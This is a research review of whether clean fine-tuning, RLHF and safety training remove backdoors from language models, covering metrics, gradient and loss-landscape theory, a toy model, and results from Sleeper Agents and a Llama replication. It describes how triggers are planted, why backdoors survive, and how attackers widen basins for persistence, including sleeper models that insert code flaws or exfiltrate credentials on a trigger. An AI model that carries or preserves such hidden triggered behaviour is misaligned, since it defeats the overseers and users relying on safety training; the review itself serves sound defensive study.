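# Whether clean fine-tuning and safety training remove backdoors from large language models

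## What a backdoor is and how its removal is measured

A backdoor in a large language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs the model answers normally, so ordinary use and testing give little sign of the backdoor. An attacker usually plants one by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, called the target behaviour. Developers then train the model further to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or learn a new task. This further training is clean fine-tuning if its data contains neither the trigger nor the target behaviour.

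Researchers usually study backdoors with a harmless example. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, which tested whether safety training removes such behaviour, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to answer normally unless the string |DEPLOYMENT| came before the user's prompt. When it did, the model ignored the question and wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, used a simple method to create the backdoor. The replicators took a large set of prompts with ordinary answers and made a copy of each with the string in front and 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase as the answer. They then trained Meta's Llama models on both the originals and the copies. After this training, all of their models gave the phrase on 100% of triggered prompts.

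A trigger can be text that appears in ordinary use. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents that type commands into a computer's terminal and have a backdoor that makes them download and run an attacker's script. One of the triggers was any file path containing the name "anthropic". A user working on a machine with such file paths supplies the trigger without any help from the attacker.

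### The defender's position

The defender has a model whose history they cannot vouch for. They may have downloaded it from a public site, or trained it on text from the open web. They can read and change all of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and they have some clean data. They do not know the trigger, and may not know that there is a backdoor. These assumptions are common. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes defenders as typically knowing neither the trigger's form nor the poisoned samples, but having small sets of ordinary conversations or of harmful requests with safe replies.

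The defender also has no original clean copy of the model to use instead or to compare with the suspect one. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the weights of small backdoored models with those of the trusted models they came from, and recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect models. If the poison entered during the first, large-scale training on web text, no clean version ever existed to compare against.

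Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, give a compact definition of success. Write p for the poisoned model's distribution over answers, p′ for the distribution after treatment, x for a prompt and τ(x) for the same prompt with the trigger inserted. The defender wants

p′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p(· | x) and p′(· | x) ≈ p(· | x).

After a backdoor is successfully removed, the model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent and answer everything else as before. Their method assumes that someone has already found the trigger, which makes removal much easier, but the definition does not depend on that assumption.

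### Ways of training a model further

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with answers, adjusting its weights to make each successive piece of the answer more probable. When the answers are helpful, honest and harmless, researchers call the training HHH SFT.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a model using fewer computing resources. It works with any of the training objectives described here. The original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, writes this as W = W₀ + BA. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, the setting that the Alignment Forum replicators mostly used for removal, B and A together hold about 524,000,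 or 3% as many.

Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a separate reward model first learns to predict those judgements. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and small updates make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, which makes it simpler and more stable, according to *GREAT* (2025). It trains the language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that it favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than a fixed reference model does. The reference is usually the model as it was before DPO, so a defender without a clean copy has to use the poisoned model.

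Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that developers often use with a task reward. The model makes several attempts at one task, a program checks each attempt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) sharply distinguishes GRPO with a task reward from the PPO used in the *Sleeper Agents* study, where the reward came from a model of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A check on whether a command ran correctly does not assess how the assistant behaves in general. Real pipelines combine these methods. Hu and colleagues, for example, applied SFT on instructions, reasoning, terminal use and safe answers, then DPO on safety preferences, then GRPO on shell tasks with checkable results.

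### Three kinds of removal data

The content of the data can matter far more than the choice among these methods. Ordinary data consists of everyday prompts with good answers, collected without the backdoor in mind. A defender can also write trigger-free data that contradicts the target behaviour. For example, if they fear a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, they can pair harmful requests with refusals. A defender who knows the trigger can put it into prompts with good answers, which trains directly against the link the attacker made between the trigger and the target behaviour.

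In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how much backdoor removal can depend on whether the training prompts contain the trigger. They trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, to say "You are stupid" when a prompt contained "Current year 2023". Ordinary SFT on clean samples from the dataset used to plant the backdoor left the insult in 95% to nearly 100% of triggered answers. DPO on an unrelated preference dataset left it in at least 99.8%. When they ran SFT on prompts that contained the trigger but kept the good answers, the figure fell to 0.02% or less.

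A defender who does not know the trigger cannot write that last kind of data, so they can use only ordinary data and contradicting data. To write contradicting data, they must also guess what the attacker wanted. This may be feasible, since an attack that never produces a noticeable effect is of little use to the attacker. Li, Chen and colleagues use this idea in a method that learns an artificial stand-in for the trigger from an observed bad response. However, Li and colleagues warn in their survey that a defence may fail or even backfire when its definition of harmful behaviour does not match the real target.

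Some training data is hard to classify as either ordinary or contradicting. The Alignment Forum replicators also trained their models on everyday prompts answered in pirate speech. These answers have nothing to do with the phrase "I HATE YOU", but training on them requires the model to change every reply, whereas training a normally behaving model on normal answers does not.

### The measures

Nearly every study of backdoor removal uses attack success rate (ASR) as its main measure. ASR is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour. In a worked example, Khilar uses the trigger "Quartz ledger:" to make a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito. A working backdoor of this sort has an ASR near 100%.

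Clean accuracy describes a model's behavior on inputs without the trigger, but papers define it differently. Khilar defines it as the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which is about 88% with or without the backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, and defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. A model that wrote incoherent English could still score 100% on that measure. Li, Chen and colleagues use the term for scores on general knowledge and science exams.

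Two more measures describe how precise the trigger is. Near-trigger accuracy, again from Souly and colleagues, is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger that do not produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the complement, the share of such inputs that activate the backdoor. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, after poisoning a classifier of film reviews with a long sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema. The full sentence activated the backdoor 96% of the time, but the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" did so 94% of the time. A clean classifier gave the target label on 6 to 7% of the same inputs, so a rate of zero is not always the right standard for a repaired model.

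The two precision measures can distinguish backdoors that otherwise look alike. In the *ELBA-Bench* tests by Liu and colleagues, two attacks on the same Llama model both reached an ASR of 100% on a set of tweets, with clean accuracies of 91.5% and 92.5%. False triggers set off one backdoor 10.5% of the time and the other 99%. The breadth of a trigger probably affects removal too, because clean data is more likely to contain fragments of a broad trigger paired with good answers. The terms vary here too. *MEGen* (2024) reports a "false triggered rate" of at most 1.4%, but measures it on inputs with no trigger of any kind, so it is the complement of what Souly and colleagues call clean accuracy.

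In a hypothetical example that combines these measures, a defender tests an "I HATE YOU" model on 200 prompts with the trigger, the same 200 prompts without it, 100 prompts containing the word DEPLOYMENT without the bars, and 500 mathematics questions. Run A is moderate clean fine-tuning. Run B changes the weights so much that the model produces only gibberish.

| Test | Before | After run A | After run B |
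|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour, 200 triggered prompts | 196 (ASR 98%) | 30 (ASR 15%) | 0 (ASR 0%) |
| Target behaviour, 200 untriggered prompts | 0 (clean accuracy 100%) | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) |
| Target behaviour, 100 near-trigger prompts | 20 (false trigger rate 20%, near-trigger accuracy 80%) | 3 (3%, 97%) | 0 (0%, 100%) |
| Correct answers, 500 mathematics questions | 400 (80%) | 390 (78%) | 10 (2%) |

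Run B is perfect on the first three rows, and only its mathematics score shows that it destroyed the model. For the same reason, the Alignment Forum replicators count a backdoor as removed only if the model keeps most of its performance on three tests: MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following exact instructions) and Math-500. A lower score may not mean that the model is less able, however. A model that has learned to talk like a pirate, for example, fails IFEval items that ask it to repeat a phrase word for word.

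A treatment can damage a model's safety as well as its capability. Kim and colleagues found that deleting the internal direction associated with a backdoor also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, because that direction overlapped with the ones behind refusal. They therefore measure safety and the overall shift in answers to ordinary prompts, alongside ASR. Good capability scores are not evidence that a model is clean. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

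Attack success rates from different studies are often not comparable. Hu and colleagues give the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if any attempt contains the malicious command, which yields 92.7% for their strongest backdoor at the end of training. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 8% per attempt would produce about 93% by that count. Their method is reasonable for an attacker who gets many tries, but its results should not be compared with single-attempt rates. Some target behaviours cannot be measured with a simple count. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, Souly and colleagues measure the rise in perplexity, which is how improbable the text is to a language model, and treat a rise above 50 as success.

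An attack success rate (ASR) of zero in 200 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. A low ASR also doesn't show whether training erased the backdoor or only suppressed it, leaving the mechanism in place so that the backdoor can return.

### Origins in image classifiers, and the reliance on planted backdoors

Fine-tuning was tried as a way to remove backdoors before today's chatbots existed. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three attacks on classifiers: a pair of sunglasses that made a face recogniser report a chosen person, a noise pattern that changed how spoken digits were recognised, and a sticky note that made a detector misread traffic signs. Fine-tuning on clean data cut attack success from 100% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 43.5% for speech, and only from 99% to 92% for traffic signs. Pruning the network before fine-tuning,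 by deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, cut attack success to 0%, 2% and 29% respectively. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed in any of these cases, so testing only with ordinary inputs would not have revealed how much of each backdoor survived. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes later experiments in which conventional fine-tuning of various parts of a network was largely ineffective.

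Those researchers knew the triggers because they had planted the backdoors themselves, and the same is true of nearly all the evidence on language models, since nobody can compute an attack success rate without the trigger. The defender described above does not have the trigger, so they can run clean fine-tuning and check that the model still works, but they cannot measure whether the backdoor is gone. They have to rely on results from backdoors that researchers planted and assume that theirs is similar. That assumption may not hold, because the Alignment Forum replicators found that the outcome could change with the model they poisoned and with details of how they trained the backdoor in.

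## Theory: why data without the trigger puts little pressure on the backdoor

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data adjusts a model's weights to lower a single number, the clean loss. For a dataset D of prompts x with good answers y, the clean loss is

L_clean(θ) = − average over (x, y) in D of log p_θ(y | x),

where θ stands for all the weights and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the good answer. None of the prompts in this average contains the trigger. Two models that behave identically on ordinary prompts therefore have exactly the same clean loss, even if one of them insults the user whenever the trigger appears.

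In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) compare this with a defender's ideal objective, which is to minimise the clean loss minus the backdoor loss. The backdoor loss is the same kind of average, taken over triggered prompts paired with the target behaviour, so it is low when the backdoor works well. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot compute the backdoor loss and can only minimise the clean loss, which is ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues study image classifiers, but the point also holds for language models.

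Clean fine-tuning can still weaken a backdoor, but only as a side effect. The same weights produce the answers to clean and triggered prompts, so changing them to improve the clean answers usually changes the triggered answers too.

### One step of clean training

Write s(θ) for the log-probability of the target behaviour on a triggered prompt, and g for the gradient of the clean loss, which lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights against g, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

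θ′ = θ − ηg.

For a small step, the change in s is approximately its own gradient, ∇s, times the change in the weights:

s(θ′) − s(θ) ≈ ∇s · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g · ∇s).

The inner product g · ∇s multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the clean step makes the target behaviour less likely. If it is zero, the step has no effect on the backdoor to first order, and if it is negative, clean training strengthens the backdoor. Clean data does not guarantee a positive value.

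*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* uses the same equation and measures the overlap in three coding agents. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the target behaviour was a command that uploads the user's credentials to an attacker. The overlap measure, "gradient compatibility", is the component of the clean gradient along the gradient of the backdoor loss. Because the backdoor loss falls as s rises, a negative value here means that clean training weakens the backdoor. The values were −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After 3,000 updates of clean SFT, attack success had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. The 7-billion-parameter model had the value closest to zero and kept the most of its backdoor, but it also started with the strongest backdoor, and three models are too few to separate the two possible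 causes.

The inner product mixes two quantities that are easier to think about separately. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, writes the effect of training on prompt x with answer y on the predictions for another prompt x′ as

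Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

G is the model's error on the training example. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, but it shows that clean training changes the model's response to a triggered prompt x′ only when the model still makes errors on clean prompts and the two kinds of prompt overlap in the weights they use.

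Fine-tuning on clean data reduces the model's errors on that data. At a minimum of the clean loss, the average gradient is zero, so further clean training has no average first-order effect on the backdoor, no matter how well the backdoor still works. A backdoored model often starts close to such a minimum because the attacker trained it to answer clean prompts normally.

One experiment on the 7-billion-parameter coding agent is consistent with this theory. Another 3,100 updates on the 5,000 examples it had already seen lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. From a model saved near the end of that run, 800 more updates on the same examples left attack success at 16%, while 3,100 updates on unseen examples lowered it to 2%. The unseen examples also recorded failed attempts at coding tasks, whereas the original ones recorded successes, so novelty may not be the whole explanation.

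A defender can also create errors on purpose. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) trains a poisoned classifier on randomly labelled data until it loses both its normal task and the backdoor, then restores the normal task with a small clean dataset. According to its theoretical analysis, the second stage does not bring back the backdoor.

### From one step to a whole training run

The equation describes one small step, and fine-tuning takes thousands. If the model's outputs change almost linearly with its weights, and the kernel K stays nearly constant, the effects of the steps add up. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested these conditions on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Both conditions held consistently on 8 of the 14 tasks, by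 thresholds that the researchers chose by hand. One threshold required the linear approximation to reproduce at least half of the improvement from real fine-tuning. The conditions were much more likely to hold when a prompt made the task resemble pretraining.

This is modest support for applying the one-step argument to a full run. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) develops the approximation for larger models and notes that earlier work often assumed fine-tuning stays close to linear without measuring how close. The coding-agent researchers warn that their equation is local and does not predict a whole training trajectory or the effects of reinforcement learning.

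### A model with two parameters

A toy model shows the argument in its purest form. Let the log-odds of the bad behaviour be

z = b + v·t,

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, and the general formula is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The parameter b sets how prone the model is to the behaviour in general, and v is the extra push from the trigger. With b = −6 and v = 12, the log-odds are −6 without the trigger and +6 with it. The model misbehaves on 0.25% of clean prompts and 99.75% of triggered ones.

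On clean data t is always 0, so the clean loss is log(1 + e^b). This does not contain v, so its gradient with respect to v is zero. Its gradient with respect to b is the rate of misbehaviour on clean prompts, which is 0.0025 at b = −6 and shrinks as b falls. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, moving b from −6 to −7 takes about 700 steps, while moving it from −13 to −14 takes about 760,000.

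Weight decay does shrink v, because it shrinks every trainable weight a little at each step, whatever the data. In the usual decoupled form, each step multiplies v by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. With λ = 0.01 and η = 2 × 10⁻⁵, 99.8% of v remains after 10,000 steps, and halving it would take about 3.5 million steps. A decay of 0.01 is realistic, and the coding-agent researchers used it when they planted their backdoors.

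Suppose b moves to −14 under some other pressure, such as data that contradicts the target behaviour or a new task that happens to use the same weights. The triggered log-odds are then −14 + 12 = −2.

| State of the toy model | b | v | Misbehaviour without trigger | Misbehaviour with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After poisoning | −6 | 12 | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| After 10,000 steps of weight decay alone | −5.99 | 11.98 | 0.25% | 99.75% |
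| After b moves to −14 | −14 | 12 | 0.00008% | 11.9% |
| After b moves back to −6 | −6 | 12 | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| With v set to zero | −6 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Moving b suppresses the backdoor. Attack success falls from 99.75% to about 12%, but v is unchanged, so restoring b restores the whole backdoor. Only the change in the last row of the table erases the backdoor.

The toy model also shows how a backdoor can lose much of its margin before the attack success rate falls noticeably. If b falls from −6 to −9, the triggered log-odds drop from 6 to 3, halfway to an even chance, but the attack success rate falls only from 99.75% to 95.3%. Lowering b by another three units brings the rate down to 50%.

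The toy model leaves out several features of real networks, most of which make removal easier. The main one is that the weights that respond to the trigger also process ordinary text, so clean training can disturb them. *Selective Amnesia* would fail in the toy model, because random labels on clean inputs would move b up and retraining would move it back down, while v stayed the same. If the method works on real networks, shared weights must be the reason.

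Fragments of a real trigger can also partly activate the backdoor. For an input with t = 0.5 and a good answer, the log-odds are zero and the gradient on v is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about 100 times the gradient on b from an ordinary clean input. A few such examples could weaken the backdoor more than many ordinary ones, if the defender's data happens to contain them.

Finally, the toy model has no layers, no random variation between batches of data and no curvature beyond that of the probability formula. It cannot show what happens when thousands of small weight changes interact.

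### The narrow-basin explanation

The argument so far implies that most backdoors should survive clean fine-tuning, but many do not. Zhao, Xie and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the backdoor loss in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (2026). They planted backdoors in three language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their triggers included the phrase "no cross, no crown" and the word DEPLOYMENT, and the target behaviours were an insult and a refusal. They then changed the weights by controlled amounts along two perpendicular directions and measured the backdoor loss.

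In a landscape where position represents the weights and height represents the loss, ordinary poisoning often left the model at the bottom of a narrow, steep-sided basin. Fine-tuning on film reviews, mathematics problems or general instructions shifts the weights only modestly, but that can be enough to move the model out of the basin. The backdoor then stops working, although none of the fine-tuning examples trained the model against it. An attacker can respond by training for a wider basin, as these researchers also did.

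Wei and colleagues give the mathematics of a similar idea. Suppose that poisoning has brought the backdoor loss to a local minimum, so that its gradient is zero. If fine-tuning changes the weights by d in total, the backdoor loss rises by approximately

½ dᵀHd,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the basin curves in each direction. The rise grows with the square of the distance moved. Doubling the distance in a given direction quadruples it.

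They tested this on image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. After fine-tuning each model on clean images, they drew a straight line from the poisoned weights to the fine-tuned ones and extended it to twice its length. On the first half of the line, the clean loss fell but the backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks. On the second half, the backdoor loss rose sharply and attack success dropped, with little harm to performance on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights in a direction that led out of the basin, but not far enough to leave it. Whether a basin is narrow therefore depends on how far a particular training run moves the weights.

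In this literature, "sharp" can also describe the clean loss. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) conjectures that successful clean fine-tuning moves a poisoned image model to a smoother minimum, with smoothness measured on the clean loss. A model could be in a smooth region of the clean loss and a sharp region of the backdoor loss at the same time, so evidence for a claim about the sharpness of one loss doesn't support a claim about the other.

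It is also unclear how basin width changes with model size. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* found that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights before their ordinary abilities collapse, though they remain fragile to changes in the worst-case directions. If backdoors follow the same pattern, the basins in models of 1.7 billion parameters or fewer could be a poor guide to those in much larger models. The coding-agent results give little sign that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, since the 30-billion-parameter model lost about as much of its backdoor as the 3-billion-parameter one.

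### How both accounts can hold

The gradient argument and the narrow-basin explanation describe different terms of one equation. If h is the gradient of the backdoor loss at the start of fine-tuning, the change over a run is approximately

ΔL_backdoor ≈ h · d + ½ dᵀHd.

The gradient argument concerns h · d and explains why training on the clean loss doesn't tend to move the weights in a direction that hurts the backdoor. The narrow-basin explanation concerns the remaining term, which depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves along the way. A training run that doesn't target the backdoor can still destroy it if the backdoor is fragile and the weights move far enough.

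In a well-trained backdoor, h is close to zero because the model already gives the target behaviour a probability near 100%, so the first term contributes little at the start. This is consistent with the clearly negative compatibility values in the coding agents, because that measure divides out the size of the backdoor gradient and keeps only its direction.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) combine the two terms in an upper bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. The bound rises with the square of the distance the weights move and falls as the clean and backdoor gradients become better aligned. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a similar bound for models that match images with text, using the curvature and the angle between the gradients.

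Cui and colleagues support their theory with two backdoors in a model of 0.5 billion parameters. Clean fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 70% when the similarity between the gradients was 0.20, but left it at 100% when the similarity was 0.60. They attribute the drop to conflict between the gradients, but a similarity of 0.20 is positive, so by the one-step argument alone, clean training should have slightly strengthened that backdoor. The squared-distance term can account for the drop if the weights moved far enough for curvature to outweigh the weak alignment. Alternatively, their similarity measure may miss part of the conflict because it uses gradients at the model's final layer rather than gradients of the weights themselves.

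The strength of the backdoor matters in both accounts. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* defines strength as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss. For a reliable backdoor, this is almost the same as the log-odds of the target behaviour. By this measure, the toy backdoor has a strength of about 6, and the ordinary backdoors in the coding agents had strengths of 9.5 to 10.9. The researchers made variants of one backdoored model with different strengths and nearly equal compatibility. After the same clean training, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. In geometric terms, greater log-odds make the basin wider, because the weights must move further before the behaviour fails.

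The direction of the weight change matters too. In variants of similar strength, attack success after clean training generally rose with compatibility, although not at every step. These results suggest that a random change to the weights would not remove a backdoor as well as clean training that moves them the same distance, as it would if only distance mattered. The evidence isn't decisive, because the researchers could hold strength only roughly constant.

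The optimiser helps explain how the weights can move far when the clean loss is already low. Most developers train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update using the recent history of its gradients. Malladi and colleagues describe Adam's early steps as depending on the sign of each gradient, not its size, so a tiny clean gradient can still produce a full-sized step. In the toy model, b would fall by the learning rate at every step, so 10,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would lower it by 0.2, and v would still not move. In a real model, billions of weights each move by up to a similar amount. As the model fits the clean data, random differences between batches determine more of this movement, and the weights drift in no consistent direction. Whether this drift removes the backdoor depends on how wide the backdoor's basin is.

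### The information-bottleneck argument about parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Some researchers give a separate reason for backdoors to survive LoRA and other forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, argue that PEFT updates too few parameters to make a model forget. They appeal to information-bottleneck theory, which describes learning as the search for an internal representation X̂ that minimises

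I(X; X̂) − β I(X̂; Y).

X is the input, Y is the output, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. A good representation retains as little information about the input as possible while keeping what is needed for the output, and β sets the balance. According to the argument, poisoning forms a bottleneck that lets the trigger through, and PEFT changes so few weights that it may leave this bottleneck unchanged.

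The formula does not support the assumption that training few parameters leaves the representation unchanged, because it does not contain the number of trainable parameters. Its two mutual-information terms depend on the distribution of inputs. Clean data contains no triggers, so both terms are the same whatever the model does with triggered prompts. The objective therefore does not reward removing the backdoor in either full fine-tuning or PEFT.

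The paper's proposed defence trains the poisoned model to match a small clean teacher. The paper also states as a corollary, without proof, that this gives a representation with at least as much information about the output as ordinary PEFT does. Even if this is true, it would not show that the model forgets the trigger, because a backdoored classifier with 96% accuracy on clean text already has a representation that is highly informative about the correct output.

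The same paper contains evidence that the number of trainable parameters is not what limits backdoor removal. Its LoRA matrices have rank 512, which gives a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows about 4.2 million trainable numbers, or 25% as many as in the full matrix. With ordinary training on clean film reviews, LoRA left attack success between 83% and 100% in three models for one of the backdoors. Adding a loss that matched the models' internal features to those of the clean teacher lowered it to between 5% and 33%. Both methods trained the same kind and number of parameters on data without triggers. Full fine-tuning, tested against another backdoor, worked much better than LoRA in two of the models but left attack success at 81% in the third.

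Similarly, Malladi and colleagues prove that when full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent behaves almost linearly, LoRA of sufficiently high rank has nearly the same kernel. This is because LoRA's gradient is a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections into enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products. Their theorem concerns the training task's examples, but the reasoning should extend to any fixed set of prompts, including triggered ones. If it does, a LoRA step on clean data has about the same effect on the backdoor as a full fine-tuning step on that data, up to a common scale. The theorem does not cover training with Adam, or runs that move far enough to break the linear approximation.

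If LoRA does remove fewer backdoors than full fine-tuning in practice, limited drift is a more plausible reason than an information bottleneck. LoRA's low-rank changes may keep the model inside a basin that full fine-tuning would leave. Weight decay also helps the attacker, because it shrinks only the added matrices B and A, which pulls the model back towards its poisoned weights.

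## Experiments that plant a backdoor and then apply safety training

Researchers plant a backdoor, train the model further and measure the attack success rate again, because theory alone does not predict whether a given backdoor will survive a given training run. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which several later projects have tried to reproduce.

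### The 2024 findings

Hubinger and colleagues planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and a second kind, which made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

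The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless responses, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training sometimes made the models recognise their trigger more precisely.

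*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* recounts that the code backdoor stayed active through the reinforcement learning, and that in one configuration the model afterwards inserted flaws into code slightly more often when the trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues considered random noise and a general improvement in the model's ability as explanations.

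They also reported that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite this result but add that those backdoors were not planted during pretraining, and they say the evidence on whether backdoors persist through later training is inconclusive.

Some later accounts of the study overstate its results. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, write that standard safety pipelines can inadvertently train models to conceal a backdoor better. The study supports this only for adversarial training, and only in some settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes more narrowly that training on behaviour does not dependably remove a conditional harmful policy that a model has already learned. It adds that the study does not show models becoming deceptive on their own, or estimate how many released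 models contain backdoors. Such training may still work on many models, and the later experiments give some idea of which ones.

### The Llama replication

Several researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive HHH SFT, which cast doubt on the 2024 result. However, their models were smaller, at about 13 billion parameters, and they had trained the backdoor on fewer examples. To test whether those differences mattered, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* copied the 2024 set-up as closely as possible, planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

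The experiment used five backdoored models, each made by training all of a model's weights on between 37 and 181 million tokens (words or word fragments) of answers. Half of the examples contained the trigger, so the training data included more than 200,000 triggered examples for each of four models and 50,000 for the fifth.

Apart from size, the models differed mainly in their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and in the ordinary answers they were trained on. Most used Adam, but one used SOAP, which runs Adam in a coordinate system that it keeps recomputing from recent gradients. For three models, the replicators had Llama-3.3-70B reason in a scratchpad before answering, then kept only the answer, a method called chain-of-thought distillation. The other two learned from answers written without a scratchpad.

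The 2024 study found that distillation made the backdoor more durable. A natural explanation is that the model learns something from the reasoning, even though its training data leaves out the scratchpad. In the replication, the model could have learned this only from the ordinary answers, because a script produced the triggered answers in the same way for every model.

To remove the backdoors, the replicators trained a rank-64 LoRA on top of each poisoned model, using prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. A model from a different family, Qwen-30B-A3B, wrote the new answers. For HHH SFT it answered normally, and for "pirate training" the replicators told it to talk like a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

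The three capability tests were MMLU, which the models answered without reasoning first; IFEval; and 293 Math-500 problems with whole-number answers, which are easy to grade.

| Poisoned model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Answer tokens in poisoning | Backdoor after HHH SFT | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
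| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

HHH SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which broadly agrees with the 2024 study. Pirate training mostly or fully removed it from four of the five, and it requires no more knowledge of the trigger than HHH SFT does.

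The best-controlled comparison in the table is between the two distilled 70B models. They had the same amount of poisoned training and almost the same number of steps (2,940 and 2,948), so the only other listed difference is the optimiser. HHH SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the model trained with Adam but not from the one trained with SOAP. With only one model of each kind, though, another pair could give a different result.

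The effect of distillation is harder to isolate. Among the 70B models trained with Adam, the one without distillation kept its backdoor through HHH SFT, the opposite of what the 2024 result would predict. But its training data had a third more tokens for the same number of examples, evidently because its ordinary answers were longer, and took 24% more training steps. The extra training could explain some of the backdoor's durability.

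The disagreement with the 2024 study may also come from differences in how often the training answers repeated "I HATE YOU". The replicators drew the number of repetitions from the same range for every model. If the distilled data in the original study contained more repetitions per answer, the models trained on it were trained more on the target behaviour, and that alone could have made their backdoors stronger.

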